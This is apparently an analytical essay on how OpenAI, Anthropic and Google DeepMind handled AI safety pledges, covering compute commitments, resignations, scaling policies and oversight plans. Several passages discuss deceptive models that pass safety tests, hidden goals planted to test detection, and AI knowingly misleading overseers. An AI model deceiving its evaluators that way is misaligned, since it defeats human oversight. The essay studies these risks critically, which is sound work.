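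In its first year, then, the team could have expected a fifth of that computing power, a twentieth, or as little as a hundredth. An allocation nowhere near 20% breaks the promise on the most generous reading. It might not on the other two, since the team existed for only ten months and the four years run until July 2027. Because the pledge was based on the 2023 amount, it also became less generous as OpenAI's computing power grew. If the total grew tenfold, for example, the pledged 20% would be only 2% of it.

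In the announcement, OpenAI dedicated the computing power to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". It called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but added that it expected many teams to contribute. The pledge therefore did not strictly entitle the Superalignment team to all of the computing power, although OpenAI presented the team and the 20% together and most people assumed the 20% was for the team.

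OpenAI answered the question publicly only after members of the US Senate, citing Kahn's article, asked in the summer of 2024 whether it would honour its commitment to devote 20% of its computing resources to "research on AI safety". Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that it would, and said the commitment had always covered safety efforts across the company rather than one specific team. Altman repeated this on 1 August in a post reproduced by NDTV, referring to at least 20% for "safety efforts across the entire company".

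This version is much easier to fulfil than the original. "Safety efforts" could include filtering a chatbot's harmful answers or monitoring its users for abuse, which are worthwhile but do little to align a superintelligence. The senators had made this broader reading easier by asking about "AI safety". OpenAI also replaced the four-year term with "a multi-year period", and in its answer on this point it did not say how much it had spent so far.

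The public evidence therefore does not prove that OpenAI broke the pledge as written, but it shows fairly well that the team at the centre of the plan could not use the pledge to get chips. If OpenAI had meant to provide most of the computing power in the fourth year, it could have said so, and the team could have planned its research around that. Computing power that arrived mainly in the last year would also have come too late for Leike's schedule, under which the automated researcher would be finished by then.

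### Other departures in 2024 and 2025

Leike was one of many safety staff who left. Kahn counted at least six others, from different teams, in the months before May 2024. Not all of their complaints were about computing power, and some of them made no complaint.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, told the news site Vox that he had gradually lost trust in OpenAI's leadership and its ability "to responsibly handle AGI". In June 2024 he and other current and former employees, mostly from OpenAI and a few from Google DeepMind, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems, have financial reasons to avoid oversight, and have only weak obligations to tell governments what they know. They considered ordinary whistleblower laws of limited use because those laws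 mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and much of what worried them was legal. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risk, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board and regulators, to tolerate open criticism, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels fail.

More specific allegations appeared that summer. In a letter to Altman, the US senator Chuck Grassley (2024) cited press reports in which employees said OpenAI had "squeezed" its safety procedures to launch GPT-4o, which it released the week Sutskever and Leike left. He also cited a report that whistleblowers had accused the company of illegally barring staff from disclosing safety risks.

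Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on AGI readiness, left in October 2024 after more than six years. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier laboratory was ready for AGI, and that he was leaving partly because of limits on what he could publish. OpenAI then broke up the AGI Readiness team, which had studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. In March 2025, Brundage accused the company of rewriting its history in a post about safety that presented its cautious release of the language model GPT-2 in 2019 as a product of outdated thinking. According to Fortune (2025), he was more worried that the post set a burden of proof under which concerns were alarmist unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and OpenAI would otherwise "just keep shipping". He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI.

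In May 2026, Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AGI readiness, testified about the same period in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. According to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, she said the company had shifted its focus from research toward commercial products during her years there. When OpenAI dissolved her team, it offered the members other jobs, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted. She also worried that the directors who joined the board after Altman's return lacked the safety experience of those they replaced.

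OpenAI also changed who ran its Preparedness team, which assesses whether models could cause catastrophic harm. It moved Aleksander Mądry, the team's head, to research on AI reasoning in July 2024, and his successor stepped down in the spring of 2025. By then, according to the company, several teams shared the work and an internal Safety Advisory Group governed it. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, but the company responded that the team remains.

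### Weighing the testimony

Kahn's sources and Leike knew the team's work firsthand. Leike ran the team, so he was unusually well placed to judge whether it had enough computing power. The sources agreed on the main facts but disagreed about details, which makes a coordinated story less likely.

Peter Salib, a law professor, thought the resignations were strong evidence that OpenAI had abandoned safety work. In Salib (2024), *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, he argued that people worried about AI risk would have left only if they had reached that conclusion, because OpenAI had the best models and enormous resources and was arguably the best place in the world for them to work. He found it implausible that Superalignment had simply become unnecessary and its leaders were trying to stay relevant, since Sutskever and Leike could easily have moved to equally prestigious work on making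 AI more capable. He also thought that an honest disagreement about the level of risk wouldn't excuse the company, because it had called the danger existential less than a year before.

Salib's argument has a weak point, which became visible six days after he published it, when Leike announced on 28 May that he was joining Anthropic. If Leike thought another company offered a better opportunity to work on alignment, he had not given up his best one by resigning. His resignation is good evidence that he preferred Anthropic to OpenAI for this research, and he knew OpenAI very well. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI had stopped taking safety seriously altogether.

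Testimony from people who leave also has a selection problem, because those who are content with how a company handles safety usually stay and attract no headlines. Fast Company Middle East pointed out that Leike's name was missing from the letter in which employees threatened to quit unless Altman returned, so he may have been at odds with Altman for some time. Not everyone who left criticized OpenAI's support for alignment research. John Schulman, who had written OpenAI's 2022 alignment approach with Leike, moved to Anthropic in August 2024 to concentrate on alignment. He said that he was not leaving for lack of support, and that OpenAI's leaders were very committed to investing in alignment research.

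Members of the Superalignment team knew how often managers refused their requests, but they may not have known how often other teams were refused. Chips were scarce, and Kahn did not report how other teams' requests fared. If managers refused most flex requests from every team, the refusals are weaker evidence of the company's attitude to safety, although a team with a public pledge behind it might reasonably have expected better. One former employee said in 2025 that safety procedures were so compartmentalised that it was hard to tell what OpenAI had promised or whether anyone had done it.

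The exit agreements distorted the record in the other direction. OpenAI had required departing employees to sign a non-disparagement clause. Those who refused would lose shares they had already earned, and the company could take back the shares of those who signed and then criticised it in public or even acknowledged that the clause existed. After Vox reported these terms in May 2024, Altman said he had been unaware of the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and promised to change the paperwork. That August, OpenAI told the senators that it would not enforce non-disparagement agreements, except where they bound both sides.

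A threat can keep people quiet even if a company never carries it out, so silence or a friendly farewell from someone who left before the change tells us little about what that person thought. Sutskever, for example, expressed confidence in OpenAI when he left, but Fortune (2025) repeated a report by the journalist Karen Hao that he had earlier said Altman should not be the one with his "finger on the button for AGI". He may have changed his mind, but his farewell post is poor evidence of it. According to the same article, Murati said in 2023 that she was uncomfortable with Altman leading the company to AGI. If Kahn's sources are right about her part in the refusals, she helped turn the team down despite sharing some of the critics' worries, so indifference to safety among OpenAI's leaders does not fully explain the refusals.

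Campbell's testimony is stronger in one respect, because she gave it under oath and Altman's side could question her. But Musk's lawyers had called her, and her memory may be unreliable. In the published account, she remembered learning at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would disband Superalignment, months after reporters had covered the team's end. The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026), and Musk said he would appeal. The verdict does not settle the dispute over computing power, because Musk's case was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission to enrich insiders.

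The testimony makes it likely that the team was short of computing power and lacked the authority to get more. It is weaker evidence for the broader claims about OpenAI's motives.

### Neglect of a technical plan

Leike complained publicly that OpenAI had made technical alignment research too hard to do. Nothing in his complaint suggests that he had come to see the research as the wrong answer. *The Breaking Point* (2025), an essay on his departure, quotes his announcement that he was joining Anthropic "to continue the superalignment mission". His new team would work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research, which is much the same programme as at OpenAI. His choice shows that he still believed in the approach.

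He did not think technology was enough, though. More chips would have addressed only one of his complaints. In the same posts he asked for more attention to security, monitoring and the effects of AI on society. He also urged his former colleagues to change the company's culture, which a thoroughgoing solutionist would have had less reason to care about.

The case therefore bears mainly on the institution test, and OpenAI does badly on resources, authority and process. It publicly promised the team computing power without telling the team how it would calculate the amount or when the computing power would arrive. Managers responsible for the rest of the company's research could refuse the team's requests, and the team apparently had no effective way to appeal. Its influence depended heavily on Sutskever, and most of Kahn's sources thought it collapsed when he lost his standing.

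Commercial pressure is a plausible reason. Chips running an alignment experiment cannot serve customers at the same time, and Leike and Campbell both described a company turning towards products. On cross-examination, Campbell accepted that OpenAI needed enormous computing power for commercial AI but said this was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". The managers may also have sincerely thought that testing current models was a better use of chips than preparing for superintelligence. This would fit Altman and Brockman's reply, and would mean the dispute was between two technical approaches to safety.

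No one has produced evidence that managers made the refusals out of solutionism, expecting alignment to be cheap or easy. Altman and Brockman admitted that they had no proven playbook, which is, if anything, evidence against that explanation. But they are open to criticism over alternatives to a technical solution, because they accepted that safety work might delay a release without saying what finding would make them delay one or who could require it.

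## Anthropic's bet on safety research at the frontier

When Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he joined Anthropic, which had already explained publicly why it was building the kind of system it feared. Anthropic published that explanation, *Core views on AI safety*, in March 2023, four months before OpenAI announced Superalignment. Several of Anthropic's founders had led the training of the language model GPT-3 and developed "scaling laws", which predict how much a model improves with more computing power, data and size. They expected rapid progress to continue. They estimated that GPT-3 took about 250 times as much computing power to train as GPT-2, and thought the computing power used to train the largest models might grow another thousandfold within five years. They put the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade at more than 10%.

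Anthropic worried about the technical alignment problem and about disruption to jobs, economies and the balance of power. Such disruption could be catastrophic in itself and could make it harder for developers to work carefully. The company said it might have preferred a transition lasting centuries, but had to "prepare for the outcomes we anticipate and not the ones we hope for".

### From experiments to frontier models

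Anthropic justifies its existence by arguing that safety research needs experiments, and that the most serious problems and many of the useful methods appear only in large models. It concludes that a developer that cares about safety must work at the frontier.

Anthropic argued for experiments by pointing out that researchers had predicted the behaviour of neural networks badly from theory. Many had long assumed that training might get stuck in "local minima", settings that any small change makes worse even though much better ones exist elsewhere. That worry proved largely misplaced, but researchers were surprised by adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that fool a model.

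This is the strongest part of the argument. OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiment illustrates it, since nobody could have worked out in advance that large models would do well on language tasks and badly on the company's own reward modelling data. But experiments only show how existing systems behave, and Anthropic expected that some problems might arise only once AI could understand its situation and deceive people successfully. Until then, researchers need theory to know what to look for. Wiener's 1960 warning was useful even though he had no misaligned AI to study.

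Anthropic gave four reasons for needing large models:

- Many of the worst problems might arise only in systems close to human level.
- Some safety methods work only on capable models. Its examples were debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge, and Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from AI feedback based on written principles.
- Researchers have to see how methods and risks change as models grow.
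- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models is likely to produce convincing evidence of it.

A later result from Burns and colleagues supports the point about methods. Their confidence loss helped large student models a great deal but slightly hurt small ones, so a team that had only small models would probably have abandoned it.

The case for large models is weaker in other kinds of safety research. Studying the effect of scale takes models of many sizes, most of them far from the frontier. Anthropic's researchers had their early successes in interpretability with vision models and small language models, where they found a mechanism that seems to explain much of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. They also chose small models for some of their most sensitive work, planning to train traits such as deception into models too weak to be dangerous.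 They said they would not do this with models capable of serious harm.

### Open models and other people's models

Safety researchers could also study frontier models that others have built. Anthropic rejected the simplest way of doing this, querying another company's model as a customer would, because interpretability, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning all require access to the model's internals. It concluded that it had to develop its own models.

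That objection does not apply to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Researchers can examine such a model's internals and retrain it, and others can repeat their work. But they can't use it to study a property that only stronger, closed models have until an open model has it too. How much this matters depends on how long they would have to wait and what other developers do in the meantime. Anthropic's four reasons show that researchers need models above a certain level of capability. Those reasons justify building the most capable model only if a delay of some months, or perhaps a year or two, would be too long. Anthropic feared that too much caution would leave careful researchers studying systems "far behind the frontier", but it did not estimate the delay or say how long a delay would be acceptable.

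A middle course would be to give public or academic researchers deep access to frontier models inside the companies that built them. This would require either the companies' consent or a law, and researchers might lose access if their results were unwelcome. Anthropic did not consider this option in "Core Views", although critics of solutionism accuse developers of overlooking institutional answers of this kind.

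When it announced its scaling policy later in 2023, Anthropic said it had consistently found frontier models to be "an essential ingredient" in developing new ways of reducing AI risk. Its researchers are in a good position to know this, but they work for a company that sells the models, and we can't tell from the claim how much they could have learned without frontier models.

Anthropic's better argument for being a company was that research alone is not enough. It wanted an organisation with the practical knowledge to put new safety methods into real systems quickly. An outside institute can invent a safeguard but cannot decide whether a developer uses it. Anthropic's approach is hard to carry out, because the company has to stay close to the leading developers, which is expensive, and still put safety first when that costs money.

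### Three scenarios

Anthropic did not claim to know how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe. It divided the possibilities into three scenarios and said what it would do in each.

In the optimistic scenario, existing methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback and Constitutional AI are largely sufficient for alignment. The main remaining dangers are deliberate misuse, automation and shifts in international power. Anthropic's alignment work would then matter less. It would mostly bring the benefits of AI sooner, and the company might turn to helping policymakers.

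In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. Anthropic thought it could do the most good in this scenario, by identifying risks and spreading safe ways to train powerful systems. It expected to make progress in the easier cases by improving methods like Constitutional AI, but its best hope in the harder ones was mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse engineer a neural network into algorithms people can understand.

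In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system broadly more intelligent than people, "and so we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems". Anthropic would collect evidence that safety techniques cannot prevent a catastrophe, and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could stop anyone from building such systems. In a "near-pessimistic" variant, the world might halt AI progress while researchers worked on safety.

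In its Superalignment announcement, OpenAI only hoped that its findings would help people "plan appropriately", whereas Anthropic stated outright that the answer might be not to build. In "Core Views", Anthropic explained what it would tell the world but not when it would itself stop building. It promised to publish commitments on that soon.

### Recognising the pessimistic scenario

Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful AI exists. A model may pass every safety test because it is safe or because it is good enough at deception.

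Suppose that researchers give the optimistic scenario a probability of 40%, the intermediate one 40%, and a pessimistic one with a skilfully deceptive model 20%. They run a test that a safe model passes 90% of the time. The deceptive model also passes 90% of the time, but the flawed and less cunning model of the intermediate scenario passes only 45% of the time. If the model passes, the probability of the pessimistic scenario becomes

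(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.18 / 0.72 = 0.25

In this invented example, the good result raises the probability of the pessimistic scenario from 20% to 25% and that of the optimistic scenario from 40% to 50%, so the optimistic scenario is still twice as likely. A test cannot distinguish a deceptive model from a safe one if both pass it equally often.

Anthropic proposed to tell the two cases apart by looking inside the model. It thought the task would be "merely very difficult" with interpretability, which it called a "big, risky bet", and nearly impossible by other means. Its plan for the pessimistic scenario therefore also depends on a technical advance, because without one the company might never get the evidence it needs to sound the alarm.

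Failed tests would be more informative, but a failed method may mean that the problem cannot be solved or only that nobody has solved it yet. Anthropic said that the failure of its safety techniques would be a key indicator of the pessimistic scenario, but not how many would have to fail or for how long. The most persuasive evidence would probably be a trend. For example, researchers might plant a harmless hidden goal in models of increasing size and find that their best methods detect it less and less often. Another worrying sign would be a hidden goal that nobody planted, in a model that had passed every test of its behaviour. Großmann's worst-case hardness results are not this kind of evidence.

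Nobody is likely to prove that alignment is impossible, so the better question is whether anyone can show a system to be safe in time. Answering it requires setting in advance a capability level at which development stops unless someone has made a convincing case for safety. Anthropic came close to this when it said it should always assume it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had sufficient evidence otherwise. But "Core Views" named no such level, and Anthropic would be judging evidence that its own products should not exist. It admitted that working on AI might bias its view of how fast the technology would progress, and bias is an even greater concern when it judges that evidence.

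### The race objection

The most obvious objection to Anthropic's strategy is that another frontier developer speeds up the race. Its research may spread, its products show competitors and investors what is possible, and other companies may hurry to keep up. Successful alignment work can add to this by making models useful enough to sell before they are trustworthy, as in Krueger's "ditch of danger". People in AI safety had long argued about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback counted as safety research, since it made chatbots profitable. Anthropic thought it counted, because later safety methods built on it and because better behaved models could help with alignment research.

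Anthropic acknowledged the wider objection and said it had to make every effort to keep its research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology. It generally did not publish research that makes AI more capable. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it, and began to release Claude only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. The delay was a sacrifice, because OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and came to dominate the market.

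The answer suited a company that stayed slightly behind the best public models, but it fits much less well when the company releases some of the best models itself, because each such release makes more capable AI available to the public. Anthropic now advertises Claude Opus 5 as a "step change improvement" for its line of models. Anthropic (2026) also announced on its website that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and had confidentially filed a draft registration with the US securities regulator. It can still keep its methods secret, but competitors can respond to a product without knowing how it works.

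No one can measure how much Anthropic has accelerated the race, because nobody knows what its competitors would have done without it. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic was the first company to publish a safety framework of its kind, and 11 others have since adopted similar ones. A company far behind the frontier would probably have had less influence. The case for Anthropic's strategy depends on this influence and its safety research together outweighing the acceleration, but the strategy's defenders have no agreed way to compare them.

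### The pause commitment of 2023

Anthropic kept its promise to publish commitments when it released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023 (Anthropic 2023). The policy ties safeguards to the capabilities of the company's models. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials, and considered its models at the time to be ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or showed early signs of being able to replicate on its own. Each higher level required stricter security and testing. Anthropic put off defining ASL-4, and compared the process to building an aeroplane while flying it.

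In its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" of new models, or hold back their release, if its scaling got ahead of its capacity to meet the safety requirements for the relevant level. By "scaling" it meant making its systems more capable, whether with more computing power or better algorithms. Anthropic called this commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of the RSP in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies.

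The tests had to give a warning before a model became dangerous, so Anthropic built in a margin. It measured progress in "effective compute", roughly the computing power a model would have needed without improvements in training methods. It tested a model after every fourfold increase, and aimed to make the tests trigger at a sixth of the level that worried it. If models became dangerous at 600 units, the tests would trigger at 100. A model that narrowly passed at 99 units would face its next test by 396, well short of 600.

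If a model triggered the tests before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training it and investigate. The company could resume training if it found that the test was too cautious. Otherwise, it would have to wait until it had defined the next level and put the required security in place. Anthropic said it would manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Anthropic measured the risk from its models against a world without other advanced AI, so that it could not use a competitor's dangerous model to excuse its own. Its stated aim was to avoid a "race to the bottom". It allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. Even then, it would loosen the restrictions only after consulting governments.

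The next versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2024 and 2025, changed the tests more than the commitment. Both describe a promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that would keep the risk "below acceptable levels". In the 2025 version, the company also said that if it could not show a model was safely below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it.

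Measuring capabilities proved harder than Anthropic had expected. In a 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late, left basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities out of some tests, and failed to design the tests in one domain to provide the sixfold margin. It judged the effect on safety minimal, and dropped the fixed margin because the science could not yet support one. The lapses were small, but the policy relies on tests to trigger a pause, and unreliable tests could miss the point at which one is required.

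### Version 3.0

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced the general commitment to pause. Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, which roughly means one able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

- **Anthropic is in the lead.** It has such a model, or will very soon, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and "delay AI development and deployment as needed to achieve this". The commitment lapses once "we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
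- **Competitors have strong safety measures.** Anthropic has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will then delay until it can "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors".

Version 3.0 commits Anthropic to delay only if it is clearly in the lead or its competitors all have strong safety measures. This leaves out what most people mean by a race, in which Anthropic is about level with a competitor that has weak safeguards. Anthropic also has no commitment to delay if the two are level and it doesn't know how good the competitor's safeguards are. Uncertainty about competitors therefore releases Anthropic from the commitment, whereas the 2025 version treated uncertainty about a model's capabilities as a reason for stronger safeguards.

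Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

In a post published the same day, Anthropic gave more practical reasons. Some of its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial was inconclusive, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Governments had moved slowly on AI safety, and the strongest safeguards might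 be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND describes the highest of its security standards for protecting models as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but said that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

According to Anthropic, the old policy pushed the company to develop better filters against chemical and biological misuse, and to activate its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. This shows that a binding rule can work when the company can comply with it. But Anthropic changed the rule before reaching a point where it could not comply, so it is unknown whether it would have stopped.

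### Replies to Anthropic's reasons

Transformer, a publication on AI policy, headlined its report on the change "The end of voluntary pauses". Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* but accepted part of the criticism. He wrote that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast" and would pause whatever others did, and that the company was responsible for this. He also said the policy had always included a warning that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. The emergency clause of 2023 was much narrower, since it concerned a reckless actor close to causing a global catastrophe, not just any competitor with weaker safeguards.

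The best reply to the collective action argument is Anthropic's own reasoning from 2023. Anthropic refused then to treat another company's dangerous model as an excuse, because every developer could use the same excuse and all of them would continue. Since February 2026 it has allowed itself to argue, in a "marginal risk analysis", that its systems add relatively little to the risk that other companies' systems unavoidably create. That argument may be true of each developer and still lead all of them to a disaster.

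Anthropic is right, though, that a unilateral pause could make the world less safe if the company that paused was doing valuable safety research and careless competitors took its customers. A promise to stop if others do is also a sensible way to deal with a collective action problem. But such a promise only works if someone can check whether the others have stopped or made their systems safe. Anthropic recognises this, and says it would probably be best for third parties to govern all frontier developers and judge their safety arguments. Until such bodies exist, Anthropic will seldom have the strong evidence about every competitor that its promise requires.

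### Changes since February 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April, it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate, and said this had also been true under version 3.0. It went a little further in version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July, saying without any condition that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer even where its commitments do not require it.

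Anthropic also changed the definition of a "highly capable" model, on which both commitments to delay depend. In version 3.4, a model qualifies if Anthropic's models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. It also qualifies if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automated research, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. For example, if computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, their combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the pace would fit two years' progress into one, for a gain of 81 times (9 × 9). But if AI tools doubled the pace while other causes halved it, overall progress would stay the same and this part of the threshold would not be met. Anthropic deliberately chose this approach because it wants to detect the start of rapid self-improvement. As a result,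 AI could be doing much of the research before either commitment to delay took effect.

### The Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports

With version 3.0, Anthropic also began to publish two new kinds of document. One is the Risk Report, due every three to six months, in which the company must assess the overall risk from its models and explain whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. If that decision relies heavily on a marginal risk analysis, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to choose the board, must also approve the report. At least one outside reviewer must examine any report on a highly capable model if the public version omits important information. In April, the trust also gained the power to demand an outside review, and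 it must now approve the reviewers.

These are useful checks, and OpenAI's Superalignment plan had nothing comparable. They require Anthropic to explain why it decides to go ahead, but they don't require it to stop when the risk is high. Anthropic specifically provides for the case in which industry-wide risk from systems like its own is high and it proceeds partly because of what others are doing.

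The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out what the company intends to achieve and by when. Its goals are, in the words of the policy, "not hard commitments", but Anthropic reports on them in public. In the version of 5 May 2026, Anthropic set the following targets, among others:

| Goal | Target date |
|---|---|
| Publish proposals for regulation that become stricter as risks increase | 1 July 2026 |
| Check systematically that Claude's training and behaviour fit its published principles, using interpretability and deliberately misaligned test models | 1 October 2026 |
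| Keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for signs of sabotage or theft | 1 January 2027 |
| Complete most of a long list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 |

The company had already postponed the first phase of its "moonshot" security research from 15 May to 30 September 2026, to put more effort into general security improvements. It wrote that it had also become sceptical of isolated networks as a practical measure within the next year or two, when powerful AI might arrive. It also finished a report on how long to keep users' data, then decided not to set a follow-up goal because it expected its ordinary processes to be enough. Both decisions may well be right, but they also show how easily the company can change a target it has set for itself.

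The timing raises a more serious concern. Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate the work of large teams of top researchers, or dramatically speed it up, as soon as early 2027. The general security improvements are not among the goals the company expects to have met by then, and their deadline is months later.

### Alternatives and licence

Anthropic did much better than OpenAI on the alternatives test in 2023. "Core Views" described a scenario in which nobody should build very advanced AI, and six months later Anthropic specified the test results that would make it stop training a model. It also planned its finances for a pause and ruled out the excuse that others were just as dangerous. The main weakness was that Anthropic ran the tests itself and could rewrite the policy.

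Since February 2026, Anthropic has only partly passed this test. It still has stated conditions for not building, or for building later, but they do not cover a close race with a careless competitor, when the pressure to continue would be greatest. In that case, Anthropic offers only to use its judgment at the time. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since called for the whole industry to slow down, which is consistent with the collective action argument but does not restore the earlier commitment.

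The licence test is whether a developer relies on a solution it expects later to justify building now. The 2023 policy did nearly the opposite. Anthropic wrote that meeting the higher safety levels might "require research or technical breakthroughs", and it promised to pause if its capabilities got ahead of its ability to comply. Under that policy, it could not count a breakthrough as a safeguard before it had happened.

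Anthropic may continue without the breakthrough under its present policy, but it justifies this by citing its competitors. A company confident that alignment would be solved in time would have little need to plan for proceeding at high risk. Competition explains the policy change better than solutionism does. The charge of solutionism is stronger against Anthropic's original argument that the safety research it expects to do justifies building frontier models now. Anthropic has never said how little that research would have to produce for this justification to fail.

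## Roadmaps of Google DeepMind, Safe Superintelligence and OpenAI since 2024

Google DeepMind published its plan for safe AGI, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), in April 2025, two years after Anthropic's "Core Views". The paper describes the plan as most similar to Anthropic's thinking, with more emphasis on security, monitoring and training models to behave well in unfamiliar situations. Like OpenAI's 2022 approach, it calls for AI to do alignment research when it can, but it treats this as a way to speed up the research, whereas OpenAI made it the main goal.

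Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever founded a month after leaving OpenAI, relies more heavily on technical breakthroughs than Google DeepMind does. OpenAI still wants an automated researcher, but has changed how it describes the researcher's purpose.

### The harms Google DeepMind covers

Shah and colleagues address severe harm, which they define as an incident that significantly harms humanity. For most risks of a new technology, they recommend releasing it in stages, watching for problems and fixing them. This approach is inadequate if the first serious problem could be a catastrophe. They give the example of the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere and had to use theory to rule this out. Early precautions are based on little evidence, so they may turn out to be useless or even harmful. Shah and colleagues therefore concentrate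 on dangers whose causes they can already foresee and postpone the more speculative ones.

They distinguish four areas of risk by what drives the harm:

- **Misuse.** A person deliberately uses AI to cause harm, for example to attack critical infrastructure.
- **Misalignment.** An AI system causes harm and knows that its developer did not intend it. It might give its overseers a convincing answer that it knows to be wrong.
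- **Mistakes.** An AI system causes harm without realising it. An agent running a power grid might overload a line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance.
- **Structural risks.** Harm arises from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it.

The plan covers only misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues leave out mistakes because they expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged release, to make severe harm of this kind much less likely. They leave out structural risks because these often call for new norms or institutions, which a developer cannot easily create.

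The plan sets aside structural risks, such as a race between developers, and so leaves out much of what the critics of solutionism care about most. Shah and colleagues call technical work "only half of the picture" and describe governance as equally important, if not more so. They explain that if one developer blocks misuse and others do not, a criminal can switch to a less secure system. They also point out that technical work can help governance. If developers learn to align a model with any target, regulators can expect models to follow standards that are too vague to write as exact rules.

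### Five assumptions about progress

Shah and colleagues state five assumptions about how AI will develop. They expect current methods, in which large models learn from data, to keep producing progress, and they see no reason for progress to stop at human level. In chess, for example, the best program had an Elo rating of 3643 in 2024, while the highest human rating ever reached was Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Given that gap, the program would be expected to score about 98.8% of the points in games between them.

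Google DeepMind's 2025 paper "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" describes the arrival date of powerful AI as highly uncertain, but plausibly by 2030. Its benchmark is a system that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It leaves the new dangers of superintelligence to future work, whereas OpenAI's 2023 plan was entirely about superintelligence. Because time may be short, the paper favors methods that a developer can add quickly to its existing training process. Some other methods might offer stronger theoretical guarantees but not be ready in time.

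Their fourth assumption is that AI research could plausibly start to accelerate once AI does much of it. This depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next. Progress would speed up if making AI software 10% better raised the research output of AI systems by 12%, but slow down if output rose by only 8%.

The last assumption is approximate continuity. Shah and colleagues expect no large, sudden jumps in general ability as long as computing power and research effort grow gradually. If this holds, they can test their methods on each new system, correct what fails, and plan only for the abilities that might appear over the next few steps, rather than for an arbitrarily capable system at once.

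Continuity in this sense does not limit how fast AI can advance in calendar time. Suppose that doubling the research effort takes a year, and that AI systems doing the research then cut this to a month. Each step in ability is as small as before, but the staff now have a month instead of a year to find and fix the new model's faults. Shah and colleagues recognise the problem and answer that AI would have to take over more of the safety work. In the fast scenario, therefore, developers can learn from each system only if automated safety research works.

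### Oversight, defence and the work given to AI

Shah and colleagues use the term "amplified oversight" for much the same idea as scalable oversight. They want people to judge an AI system's output as well as they would if they understood all the system's reasons for producing it and had unlimited time to reflect. One method is a form of debate, in which two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers. The aim is to break a question that is too hard for people into a series of easier ones. People may be biased even on the easier questions, in which case the researchers would try to measure the bias and correct for it.

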